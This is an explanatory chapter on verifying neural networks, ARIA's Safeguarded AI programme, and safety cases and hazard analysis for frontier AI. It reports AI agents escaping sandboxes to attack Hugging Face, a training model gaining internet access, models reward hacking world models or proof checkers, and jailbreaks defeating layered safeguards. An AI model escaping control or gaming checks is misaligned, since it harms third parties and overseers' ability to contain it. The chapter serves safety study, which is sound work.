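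Machine learning researchers did adopt some of the engineers' vocabulary. In September 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave them a new research roadmap. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. The new roadmap organised much of the research around hazards: building systems that withstand them, identifying them, and reducing them when people put the systems to use.

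## Formal verification of learned systems, 2010 to 2026

AI safety and safety engineering have come closest to sharing a technique in formal verification. Proofs about ordinary programs relied on a specification and readable code, but a trained neural network usually has neither. According to the blog post *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), reviewers of the research concluded in 2003 that such networks "do not fit into the current paradigms of software development and certification".

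### What can be proved about a network

Without a precise definition of a pedestrian, nobody can prove that a network recognises one. What people can prove is a statement of this form:

for every input x in a region X, the output N(x) is in a set Y.

This is much like one of Hoare's triples, with the network N in place of a command. Many modern networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs, passes on the total if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero:

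ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Here is a network with a single ReLU, which limits the speed of a delivery robot. The input x is the speed somebody requests and the output y is the speed the robot will use, both in kilometres an hour:

h = max(0, x − 20)

y = x − h.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y stays between 0 and 20 for every request from 0 to 30. The engineer can push the whole interval through the network one step at a time:

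1. x is between 0 and 30.
2. x − 20 is between −20 and 10.
3. h is between 0 and 10, because the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
4. y is between 0 − 10 and 30 − 0, so between −10 and 30.

These limits are correct but too loose to prove the property. The figure of 30 combines the highest request with h = 0, although h is 0 only when the request is 20 or less.

Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x is at most 20, h is 0 and y equals x, which is between 0 and 20. If x is more than 20, h is x − 20 and y is 20. The property therefore holds for every request in the interval, including fractions that nobody would test.

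For requests between 0 and 15, the engineer would not need to split the range into cases, because the ReLU outputs zero throughout. Larger regions and networks need more splitting. Each ReLU can double the number of cases, much as each on/off switch does in model checking.

### From 20 units to an aircraft system

Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, described one of the first practical methods. Their networks used units with a smooth curve instead of a ReLU's sharp corner. They replaced each curve with a rougher approximation that an existing program, HySAT, could check, and showed that if the approximate network is safe, the real one is too. If HySAT finds a dangerous input, it may be dangerous only in the approximate network, in which case the method refines the approximation and runs the check again. The method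 could handle only about 20 hidden units, the units between a network's inputs and outputs.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified much larger networks, prototypes that engineers had developed for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on aircraft. A set of 45 networks could replace the table with less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs, five inputs (such as the distance to the other aircraft) and five outputs. The outputs scored "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the lowest score marked the best advice.

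Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice somewhere between the tested points. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks a given property, and proves the property if it can show that no such input exists. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear equations and inequalities. A ReLU isn't linear, so Reluplex treats its input and output as separate variables, lets their values temporarily break the ReLU's rule, and corrects them during the search. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it several times. Often, only about a tenth of the ReLUs had to be split.

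Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
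| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart vertically, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | Not given |
| If they are far apart vertically and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

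The last result confirmed a fault that had also shown up in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable, so the property needed changing rather than the networks. The networks tended to repeat their previous advice, which could be a turn even when the other aircraft was far away.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method is fast on every network. Reluplex rounded its numbers to save time, so an error in its proofs was unlikely but possible.

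None of the ten properties states that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other. Proving that would require a model of how both aircraft fly, and Katz and colleagues left it for future work.

### The yearly competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports eleven.

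The 2026 competition included the ten ACAS Xu properties, which made 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools, including the one in the table's fifth row, solved all 186, so each tool took at most six hours in total. Some of the gain comes from faster hardware, but much of it from better methods.

The best tools keep track of sloping lines instead of plain intervals. In the speed limiter, h is never below x − 20, and for requests from 0 to 30 it is never above x/3. So

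y ≤ x − (x − 20) = 20

y ≥ x − x/3 = 2x/3 ≥ 0.

This proves the property without splitting the problem. In larger networks the lines are often too loose to prove it, so the tools split the problem and draw tighter lines.

The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 18 problems about it. Each problem was to determine whether particular changes to the pixels of one photograph could alter the network's label for it. If they cannot, the network is called locally robust for that photograph. Local robustness is much weaker than correctness, since a network that labels every photograph "cat" has it too.

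Proofs are easier for networks trained with verification in mind, but those networks tend to be less accurate. One of them classified 57% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and was provably correct on only 35% of the set when each colour value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of the same photographs correctly, but without such a proof.

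Verification tools make mistakes. On a set of problems that included deliberately hidden counterexamples, the organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from one leading tool and one such answer from α,β-CROWN. The organisers usually discover a wrong proof only when another tool produces an input that breaks the property, so an error shared by all the tools could go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues would like every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

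Some of the verification problems come from industry. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed networks that estimate how long a component will last, because aviation regulators will want evidence about such networks before approving them. Seven tools solved all 62 problems involving these networks.

Chatbots are only a small part of the competition. One set of problems uses two networks with 128 hidden units each, one of which recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verification tools then check a box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of the sentence. A proof covers every point in the box, but not the language model or rewordings that fall outside the box. A counterexample might be a point that matches no sentence.

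### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a network covers its output but not the effects of that output. In May 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers should prove properties of an AI system and its surroundings together. Dalrymple's co-authors included Clark Barrett, who had helped create Reluplex, and Steve Omohundro, who had argued that AI systems would resist being switched off.

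Their proposal has three parts. For an insulin pump controlled by AI, they might look like this:

1. The world model describes how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. It would cover how a patient's blood sugar changes with insulin, food and exercise.
2. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. It might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stay below one in a million.
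3. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. This can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the chance of a violation.

The world model can leave out details if it makes cautious assumptions about them. It doesn't have to predict when the patient will eat if it allows for everything from no meal to a very large one. A proof would then cover the skipped meal that, as described earlier, the pump's designers forgot. But if the model allows for too much, there may be no dose that the verifier can approve.

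The guarantee also depends on the model being right. Suppose the verifier puts the chance of harm at one in a million, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model leaves out something important. Then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(model is wrong) = 0.000001 + 0.01.

The total is about 1 in 100, and even a perfect proof would hardly reduce it. As with AECL's fault tree, a very small number can distract people from the assumptions behind it.

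### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple got a chance to try the idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which he directed, began in 2024. In the original plan, a powerful AI system might propose a schedule for an electricity grid, and a "gatekeeper" would let operators use the schedule only if it came with a guarantee. This was Rushby's idea of minimum competency on a much larger scale. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

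ARIA has since abandoned much of that plan. In late 2025 it cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to appear soon without ARIA's help. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids and supply chains. A gatekeeper is of little use if people can get the same abilities elsewhere, and ARIA had assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now describes that assumption as false.

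Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, though he remains an adviser. In May 2026, she wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved the £18 million meant for specialised AI into open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs.

As of October 2026, the programme has £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. It is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from code on Android devices to software that contains AI agents. More teams can apply by 31 October for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

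ARIA's chief executive is Kathleen Fisher, one of the engineers MIRI interviewed in 2013 and 2014. Her earlier Pentagon programme used seL4 and other verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by testers. Safeguarded AI began as a plan for controlling very powerful AI, but much of its present work would have been familiar to the seL4 team. This change probably makes the programme more likely to produce something useful by 2027, but less likely to show how to control a superhuman system.

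### Can anyone specify harm, or model the world?

The insulin pump is a convenient example because its main danger can be defined by a number that a sensor can measure. Nobody has a formula for whether a chatbot's advice is manipulative, or whether its answer to a chemistry question will help someone commit a poisoning. A developer could prove that a chatbot never prints certain words, but that would prevent very little of the harm a chatbot can do.

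Supporters can reply that a partial specification is still useful, as it was for loading aircraft. Ammann also wants affected people to help decide which risks are acceptable, and suggests limiting the chance of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. These ideas help people choose a specification when they can already describe the harm, as they can for pumps and power grids. So far, they haven't produced a specification for a general-purpose assistant that is precise enough for a proof.

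The world model raises a similar problem. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the model should cover all the potential effects that matter to the specification. For a system that designs new proteins, this might include biology that nobody understands yet. A capable system may also be especially likely to run into the model's mistakes. If it searches through millions of plans for one that scores well, it may pick a plan because the model wrongly predicts that it will be harmless. This is a form of reward hacking in which the system exploits errors in the world model instead of errors in the reward.

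One response is to keep checking the model while the system runs. If the patient's blood sugar behaves in a way the model doesn't allow, the pump can switch to a simpler backup controller. That works if the warning comes early enough and the backup is safe, as in the experiments with gas turbines.

Another response is to start with a narrower domain. In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA argues that attacks made purely by sending data to computers have a limited number of entry points, so defenders could in principle secure them all. This is a good reason to start with software, but it doesn't cover attacks that rely on deceiving people, such as phoning an employee to ask for a password.

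### Proofs written by language models

Scale looks like the hardest objection to answer directly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 competition. Even if a tool could handle a network that large, someone would still have to specify what to prove about it.

Developers can also check a language model's output instead of verifying the model itself. If the model writes a program along with a proof that the program is correct, a small, trusted program can check the proof, so developers don't have to trust the model. If AI could do most of the work that the seL4 team did by hand, formal proof might become practical for much more software.

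Language models can now write many small programs along with proofs that the programs meet their specifications. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues reported giving ordinary language models thousands of formal specifications and asking for a program and proof for each. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but on only 27% in Lean, where they had to write more of the proof themselves. The sets of problems differed between languages, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Most of the programs were far smaller than an operating-system kernel.

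Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 verification competition, was "vibe-coded", meaning its developers had AI write the code from instructions in ordinary language. It solved 3,108 problems in the main part of the competition, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. One of its developers, Stanley Bak, is an expert on verification and helps organise the competition, so a beginner might not do as well. The result shows that AI can help write a good verification tool, but nobody has proved that Vibecheck itself is correct.

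Large, practical systems are a harder test. Ammann writes that the effort required for proof has historically scaled poorly with system size, and that AI should change this. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an article written from ARIA's perspective, treats it as an open question whether AI can extend proof to the kind of critical software industry uses. ARIA is funding its cybersecurity projects partly to find out.

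If proofs became easier to produce, mistakes in specifications would matter more. Suppose somebody asks a language model for a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and the proof is very short. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A model trained to produce proofs that pass the checker may learn to exploit such gaps, much as OpenAI's boat-racing program learned to drive in circles.

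Ammann acknowledges that as machines do more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions. He wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and odd cases. The seL4 specification was short enough for people to check. But if AI agents write millions of lines of code, even a specification a tenth as long may be more than anyone will read carefully.

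## Safety cases and hazard analysis come to frontier AI, 2020 to 2026

Nobody can yet prove that a whole chatbot is safe, so its developers need another basis for deciding whether to train or release it. Makers of aircraft and reactors have used hazard analysis and safety cases for such decisions for decades. In about 2020, safety engineers began explaining these methods to AI developers, and increasingly to developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some developers adopted the vocabulary in 2024. OpenAI adopted more of the practice in 2026, after its agents broke into another company's computers.

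### Leveson's lessons, applied to AI

Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) took seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and explained what each meant for AI. Dobbe and Raji had earlier criticised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and by 2022 Dobbe was at Delft University of Technology.

| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's advice for AI |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, including how people use a model's output |
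| Accidents involve people and institutions, and a chain of events can't fully describe them | Set limits on use, such as letting a car steer itself only where its cameras can cope |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Write down what the system must be able to do, observe and predict |
| An operator's surroundings produce "operator error" | Give operators time, feedback and more than one way to step in |
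| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include outside suppliers, such as cloud computing companies, in the hazard analysis |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Use audits, accident investigations and reporting systems to notice the drift |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Make it safe for staff to report problems |

Predictive policing illustrates the first lesson. If programmers remove bias from a program that predicts where crimes will happen, officers may still make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they already patrol most. Retraining the program on those arrests brings the bias back, and nobody who examined only the original program would have predicted this.

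Dobbe illustrated the third lesson with a scandal in the Netherlands, where officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. A program that classified people by risk played a part. Many families fell into debt, and some had to sell their homes. In Leveson's account, anything that controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and a model of the process. Dutch officials could act, but they relied on information they should not have used, had no model of what a false accusation does to a family, and had no rule to prevent one. A more accurate program would not have fixed this. If it wrongly flagged only 1 in 100 of 500,000 families, officials would still wrongly accuse 5,000 and have no good way to find out which ones.

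Dobbe warned that it would be naive to expect these methods to transfer easily, because AI systems are so flexible. He thought the methods might be most useful for showing when not to use AI at all.

### Eight steps for an autopilot

In November 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, held a conference in Berkeley on safety frameworks. These are documents in which AI companies describe how they will manage severe risks. Two of the speakers, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, had both written about checking AI software in 1988. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, set out how engineers make something like an autopilot safe:

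1. They describe its surroundings, including the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the pilots.
2. They state what it must do there, such as keep the aircraft within a certain range of altitudes.
3. They look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it.
4. They write safety requirements, for example that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. They check that these requirements deal with every hazard, including new ones that the safeguards create.
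6. They specify how the autopilot will work.
7. They build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. They argue in a safety case that all of this is enough.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern airliner accident has come from a failure at the seventh step. They trace the accidents to the fifth step, and often to earlier steps. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after a single faulty sensor on each led a flight-control program to push the nose down repeatedly. The program worked as specified, but Boeing had not properly addressed the hazard of one faulty sensor.

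Verification is still important despite this record. Airliner software passes the seventh step because people can read it and companies spend heavily on checking it. Nobody can read a neural network that way, so the sixth and seventh steps are hard for any learned system. The first five are also hard for frontier models, because their developers don't know what customers will use them for.

Bloomfield and Rushby examined the frameworks of several companies and governments and found no discussion of guards (separate components that check a system while it runs) or of how to design a whole system around an unreliable part. The companies mostly relied on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and on further training of the same model. Bloomfield and Rushby compared this to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They had a higher opinion of Dalrymple's proposal for guaranteed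 safe AI, but found that it covered only steps 1, 4 and 7. It left out hazard analysis and checking the requirements, which they consider among the hardest steps and the most likely to go wrong.

They also thought the frameworks focused too much on worst cases. A small risk can become intolerable when a company takes it often enough. If a chatbot has a billion conversations a day and gives seriously harmful advice in 1 of every 10 million, it gives that advice 100 times a day.

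### "Safe general-purpose AI"

The first full International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, appeared in January 2025. The experts concluded that technical methods could not reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs, and that these methods gave no numerical guarantees like those in other safety-critical industries. About a week later, Dobbe responded in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that this was unsurprising, because the experts had looked mainly for technical remedies. They had recommended system safety approaches at the start of their chapter on managing risks, but left them out of the summary that most officials would read.

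He also objected to the phrase "unintended harm" for the results of malfunctions that a developer could foresee. If a company sells lawyers a chatbot that it knows invents court cases, the resulting harm is hardly accidental.

Dobbe concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because safety depends on how people use a system. This is a little too strong. Bloomfield and Rushby note that American regulators certify engines and propellers as well as whole aircraft, although they don't certify software separately. An engine maker can state the conditions in which its engine works, and the aircraft maker must respect them. A model's developer could similarly state conditions for particular uses, but it could not honestly call the model safe for every use.

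The 2026 edition of the report gives more space to companies' risk management and describes defence in depth, the use of several layers of safeguards in case one fails. This answers part of Dobbe's criticism, although a list of safeguards is not a hazard analysis of a particular system.

### Safe AI, or safe use of AI

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, October 2025) argues that aligning an opaque AI system is intractable, and that developers should engineer systems that use AI safely instead of trying to build "safe AI". Engineers would treat the AI as an untrusted black box and put checks around it.

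How well this works depends on how much of the system is AI. In a self-driving car, ordinary software can check much of what the neural networks propose. A program that plans deliveries has a definite purpose, so engineers can list its hazards. General assistants that operate a computer as an office worker would rely on AI the most. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that correct answers from these assistants are hard to specify or check for. The checker will often need AI too, and they say this AI should be different from the one it monitors and demonstrably more reliable.

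They wanted policymakers to focus on "artificial fairly good intelligence" (AFGI), meaning systems only slightly more capable than those of 2025. They called existential risk remote and considered the attention it gets a distraction that amounts to regulatory capture.

Nine months later, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents on supposedly isolated computers when the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident showed that checks outside the model were important, as Bloomfield and Rushby had said. But they had also told regulators to focus on deployed systems and their applications, and here the dangerous system was a laboratory testing agents that had no customers and no application.

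The incident makes loss of control look less like a distraction, even though it didn't involve superintelligence. In August OpenAI also decided that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have cybersecurity capabilities at the critical level, the highest in its framework.

It also seems wrong to give up on alignment when nobody can build a perfect guard. If a guard misses 1 in 100 escape attempts, a model that tries to escape in 1 of every 10 tasks succeeds in 1 of every 1,000. If better training cuts its attempts to 1 in 1,000 tasks, it succeeds in 1 of every 100,000. Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that developers can't measure the rate of attempts well enough to rely on it. That is a good reason not to depend on alignment alone, but not a reason to stop working on it.

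### Three safeguards that fail together

AI companies often call their protections "guardrails". An engineer can calculate how hard a car must hit a steel guardrail to break through it, but nobody can do that calculation for a chatbot's guardrail, which may be another trained model that looks for dangerous questions. Researchers at York have proposed replacing the metaphor with layers of protection and a hierarchy of controls, which ranks safety measures in order of preference. For example, it ranks narrowing the slot on a shredder above adding a warning sign.

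The best way to keep a chatbot from helping someone make a biological weapon would be to leave the dangerous knowledge out of its training data. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that developers can't do this completely, because there is too much data to check. Developers therefore add layers of protection, which might include training the chatbot to refuse and filtering both questions and answers.

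Suppose each safeguard fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or 1 in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats all three at once. Then

P(all three fail) ≈ 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ = 0.001 + 0.0000007,

or about 1 in 1,000. The system is a thousand times less safe than the first calculation suggested, and almost all of the risk comes from the shared causes.

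Reliability engineers call that tenth the beta factor, and it greatly affects how a company should spend its money. Halving each safeguard's separate failures would barely change the total risk, and adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would not help much either. But reducing the shared fraction of failures from a tenth to a hundredth would cut the risk to about 1 in 10,000.

The three safeguards on a chatbot can easily share a weakness. If a company builds all of them from the same language model, a request disguised as a scene from a novel may get past every one. Attackers search for such requests, so the safeguards may fail together much more often against them than with ordinary users. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes even though nobody was trying to exploit them. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that varied safeguards improve reliability, but they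 write that it is very difficult to say by how much.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI in March 2024. They described four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the model would behave well even without safeguards, or, for very advanced systems, that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. In October, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggested that companies could use safety cases to regulate themselves and that governments could require them.

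The idea spread quickly. The UK institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks. The institute's researchers also drafted sample arguments, including one that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. This is the easiest type of argument to support, because testers can give the model hacking tasks and see whether it fails, but it goes out of date as models improve. A company whose model can carry out serious attacks has to argue that its safeguards would stop them, which is much harder to show.

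Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, argue that these safety cases have the name of the method but lack much of the work it involves. Most concern the decision to release a finished model, and the case for its safety is that testers didn't find it doing anything dangerous. An airliner is safe to fly because of thousands of design decisions made before it is tested, and test flights are only part of the evidence. For an AI model, those earlier decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to use a design whose reasoning people can't follow.

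They also found mistakes in how AI researchers had used safety cases. One sample argument cited evidence for the claim that a model posed no risk of new cyberattacks, but didn't explain why the evidence supported it. Clymer and colleagues had also suggested that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Haddon-Cave had proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases after the Nimrod accident, but Britain's Ministry of Defence had rejected the idea.

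Defining the hazards is harder than correcting these mistakes. Clymer and colleagues defined a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm. A safety engineer already treats the wrong goal as a hazard, and uses the amount of potential harm to decide how much effort to spend on it.

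Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, objects instead that writing a safety case encourages bad reasoning. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing what engineers call "paper safety". His objection also resembles Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias, so he and the engineers may disagree less than they appear to. The Nimrod's safety case shows that experienced engineers can produce paper safety too.

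York's own proposal, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Paterson, Ryan and colleagues, 2025), is broader. It calls for each safety case to cover the whole system, whether that system uses a narrow AI program or a frontier model. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also extended its monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored.

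The new measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access because of a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026).

On 28 September, during that halt, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They propose that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

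Some of the guidelines would be familiar to any safety engineer. Several senior managers should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should store records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them, much as an aircraft's flight recorder does. It also notes that the guidelines don't cover models in use by OpenAI's staff or the public.

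York's paper had recommended safety cases that start during development, and OpenAI's guidelines do start there. The Hugging Face incident probably influenced this more than the paper did. The vetoes give reviewers real power, but the reviewers are the company's own executives. They know the technology well but also have reasons to want the run to continue.

By November OpenAI was saying it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out several layers of protection and says the company should not have relied on sandboxing (the use of isolated computers) alone. During training, OpenAI now depends on both sandboxing and monitoring, and gives frontier models no live internet access. After release, it depends more on alignment and on controls built into the product. It also regularly has its strongest models try to break out so that staff can find the gaps.

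Around the start of December, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed requiring every company to show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass agreed limits on capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. A limit based on perplexity would be only loosely related to danger, because perplexity describes only the model, whereas the integrity levels in IEC 61508 depend on how much harm a failure could do in a particular machine.

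### An STPA of a language-model system

Leveson's method, STPA, looks for commands that would be unsafe to give, to omit, or to give at the wrong time. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Shalaleh Rismani, Dobbe and AJung Moon tried it on three kinds of machine learning system, including a generative model built on the transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. They reported that the main steps worked with a few changes. They drew control diagrams of the development process as well as the finished product, so they could trace a possible harm back to somebody who could prevent it. Their study shows that STPA can be applied to such systems, but not that a company using it would have fewer accidents.

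The method might find, for example, that OpenAI's command to stop a run could come too late to be safe. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a problem. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff then had to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. By November, OpenAI had a central control that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds. If the August targets still apply, the slowest permitted response takes just over an hour. In that time, an agent that acts every ten seconds could take about 360 actions, and 1,000 such agents could take about 360,000.

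The 35-second control would therefore make little difference in the slowest case, because nearly all the delay comes before anyone uses it. An analyst would probably recommend pausing the run before investigating. But frequent false alarms would then tempt staff to raise the alert threshold. This is the kind of drift towards higher risk that Dobbe describes in his sixth lesson.

### Audits and accident investigations

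The law requires less outside checking of frontier models than of aircraft. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but it doesn't require them to hire an auditor. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, because companies that sign it agree to independent outside evaluations of their riskiest models, with some exceptions. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) explains how the company's practices relate to both.

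An outside evaluation of a model is also narrower than the audits Dobbe recommended. He wanted auditors to check whether a system's safety limits still hold in practice, at every level from operators to managers, and to include the people the system affects. He also thought audits should not be punitive, because staff who expect punishment tend to hide problems.

Outside researchers also looked into the Hugging Face incident. But private researchers have no legal power to demand a company's records, and the company doesn't have to respond to their findings.

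Aviation investigators are in a much stronger position. The US National Transportation Safety Board is a permanent public body that can compel companies to hand over evidence. It is separate from the regulator, so it can criticise the regulator's rules. Lawyers can't use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which helps keep investigations focused on causes instead of blame. The Department of Transportation must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days.

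Investigations this thorough can be too slow for AI. The Board took 20 months to finish its report on the Uber crash in Arizona, and a frontier developer would release several new models in that time. The Board used those months to examine how Uber managed safety, as well as the operator's phone use. AI incidents will probably need both a quick account of what happened and a slower investigation of how the company allowed it.

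Pilots and air traffic controllers also use confidential systems to report events that hurt nobody, so that others in aviation can learn from them. The DNS leak in September hurt nobody either, but other companies could learn from it only because OpenAI chose to describe it.

### Do the methods transfer?

Feakins and colleagues accept that many of safety engineering's quantitative methods will be hard to apply to frontier AI, and they doubt that formal methods can work for general-purpose networks. They think hazard analysis, hazard logs and structured arguments should still work, because these don't depend on the particular technology.

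A frontier model has no fixed use, so nobody can list all of its hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through a few representative uses in detail. They also recommend borrowing from nuclear power, where engineers choose a worst credible event of each type, such as the largest likely tsunami, and design the plant to survive it. They acknowledge that finding a set of events that covers enough of what AI can do may be hard. Responsibility is also a problem, because a small firm that builds a legal chatbot on another company's model knows how lawyers will use the chatbot but can't inspect the model. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to give such firms access to safety evidence and ways to attach their own checks.

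There are also few useful failure statistics, because models change every few months and nobody can wait for catastrophes to happen in order to count them. Engineers sometimes avoid the need for statistics by making an accident impossible. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material. This argument is much stronger than an estimate of a very small probability. The nearest equivalent for AI is to give an agent no internet connection. Unlike the reactor argument, which rests on physics, the isolation of OpenAI's agents depended on settings that somebody could get wrong.

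The lack of a specification matters less for safety than for correctness. Nobody can specify the perfect holiday, but a travel company can require that its AI agent never spend more than £500 or send a passport number to an unapproved website. Ordinary software can enforce both rules without knowing how the agent works. Rushby's checks on loading plans in 1988 took the same approach and had the same limit. The company couldn't use such rules to detect whether the agent had given a customer dangerous medical advice.

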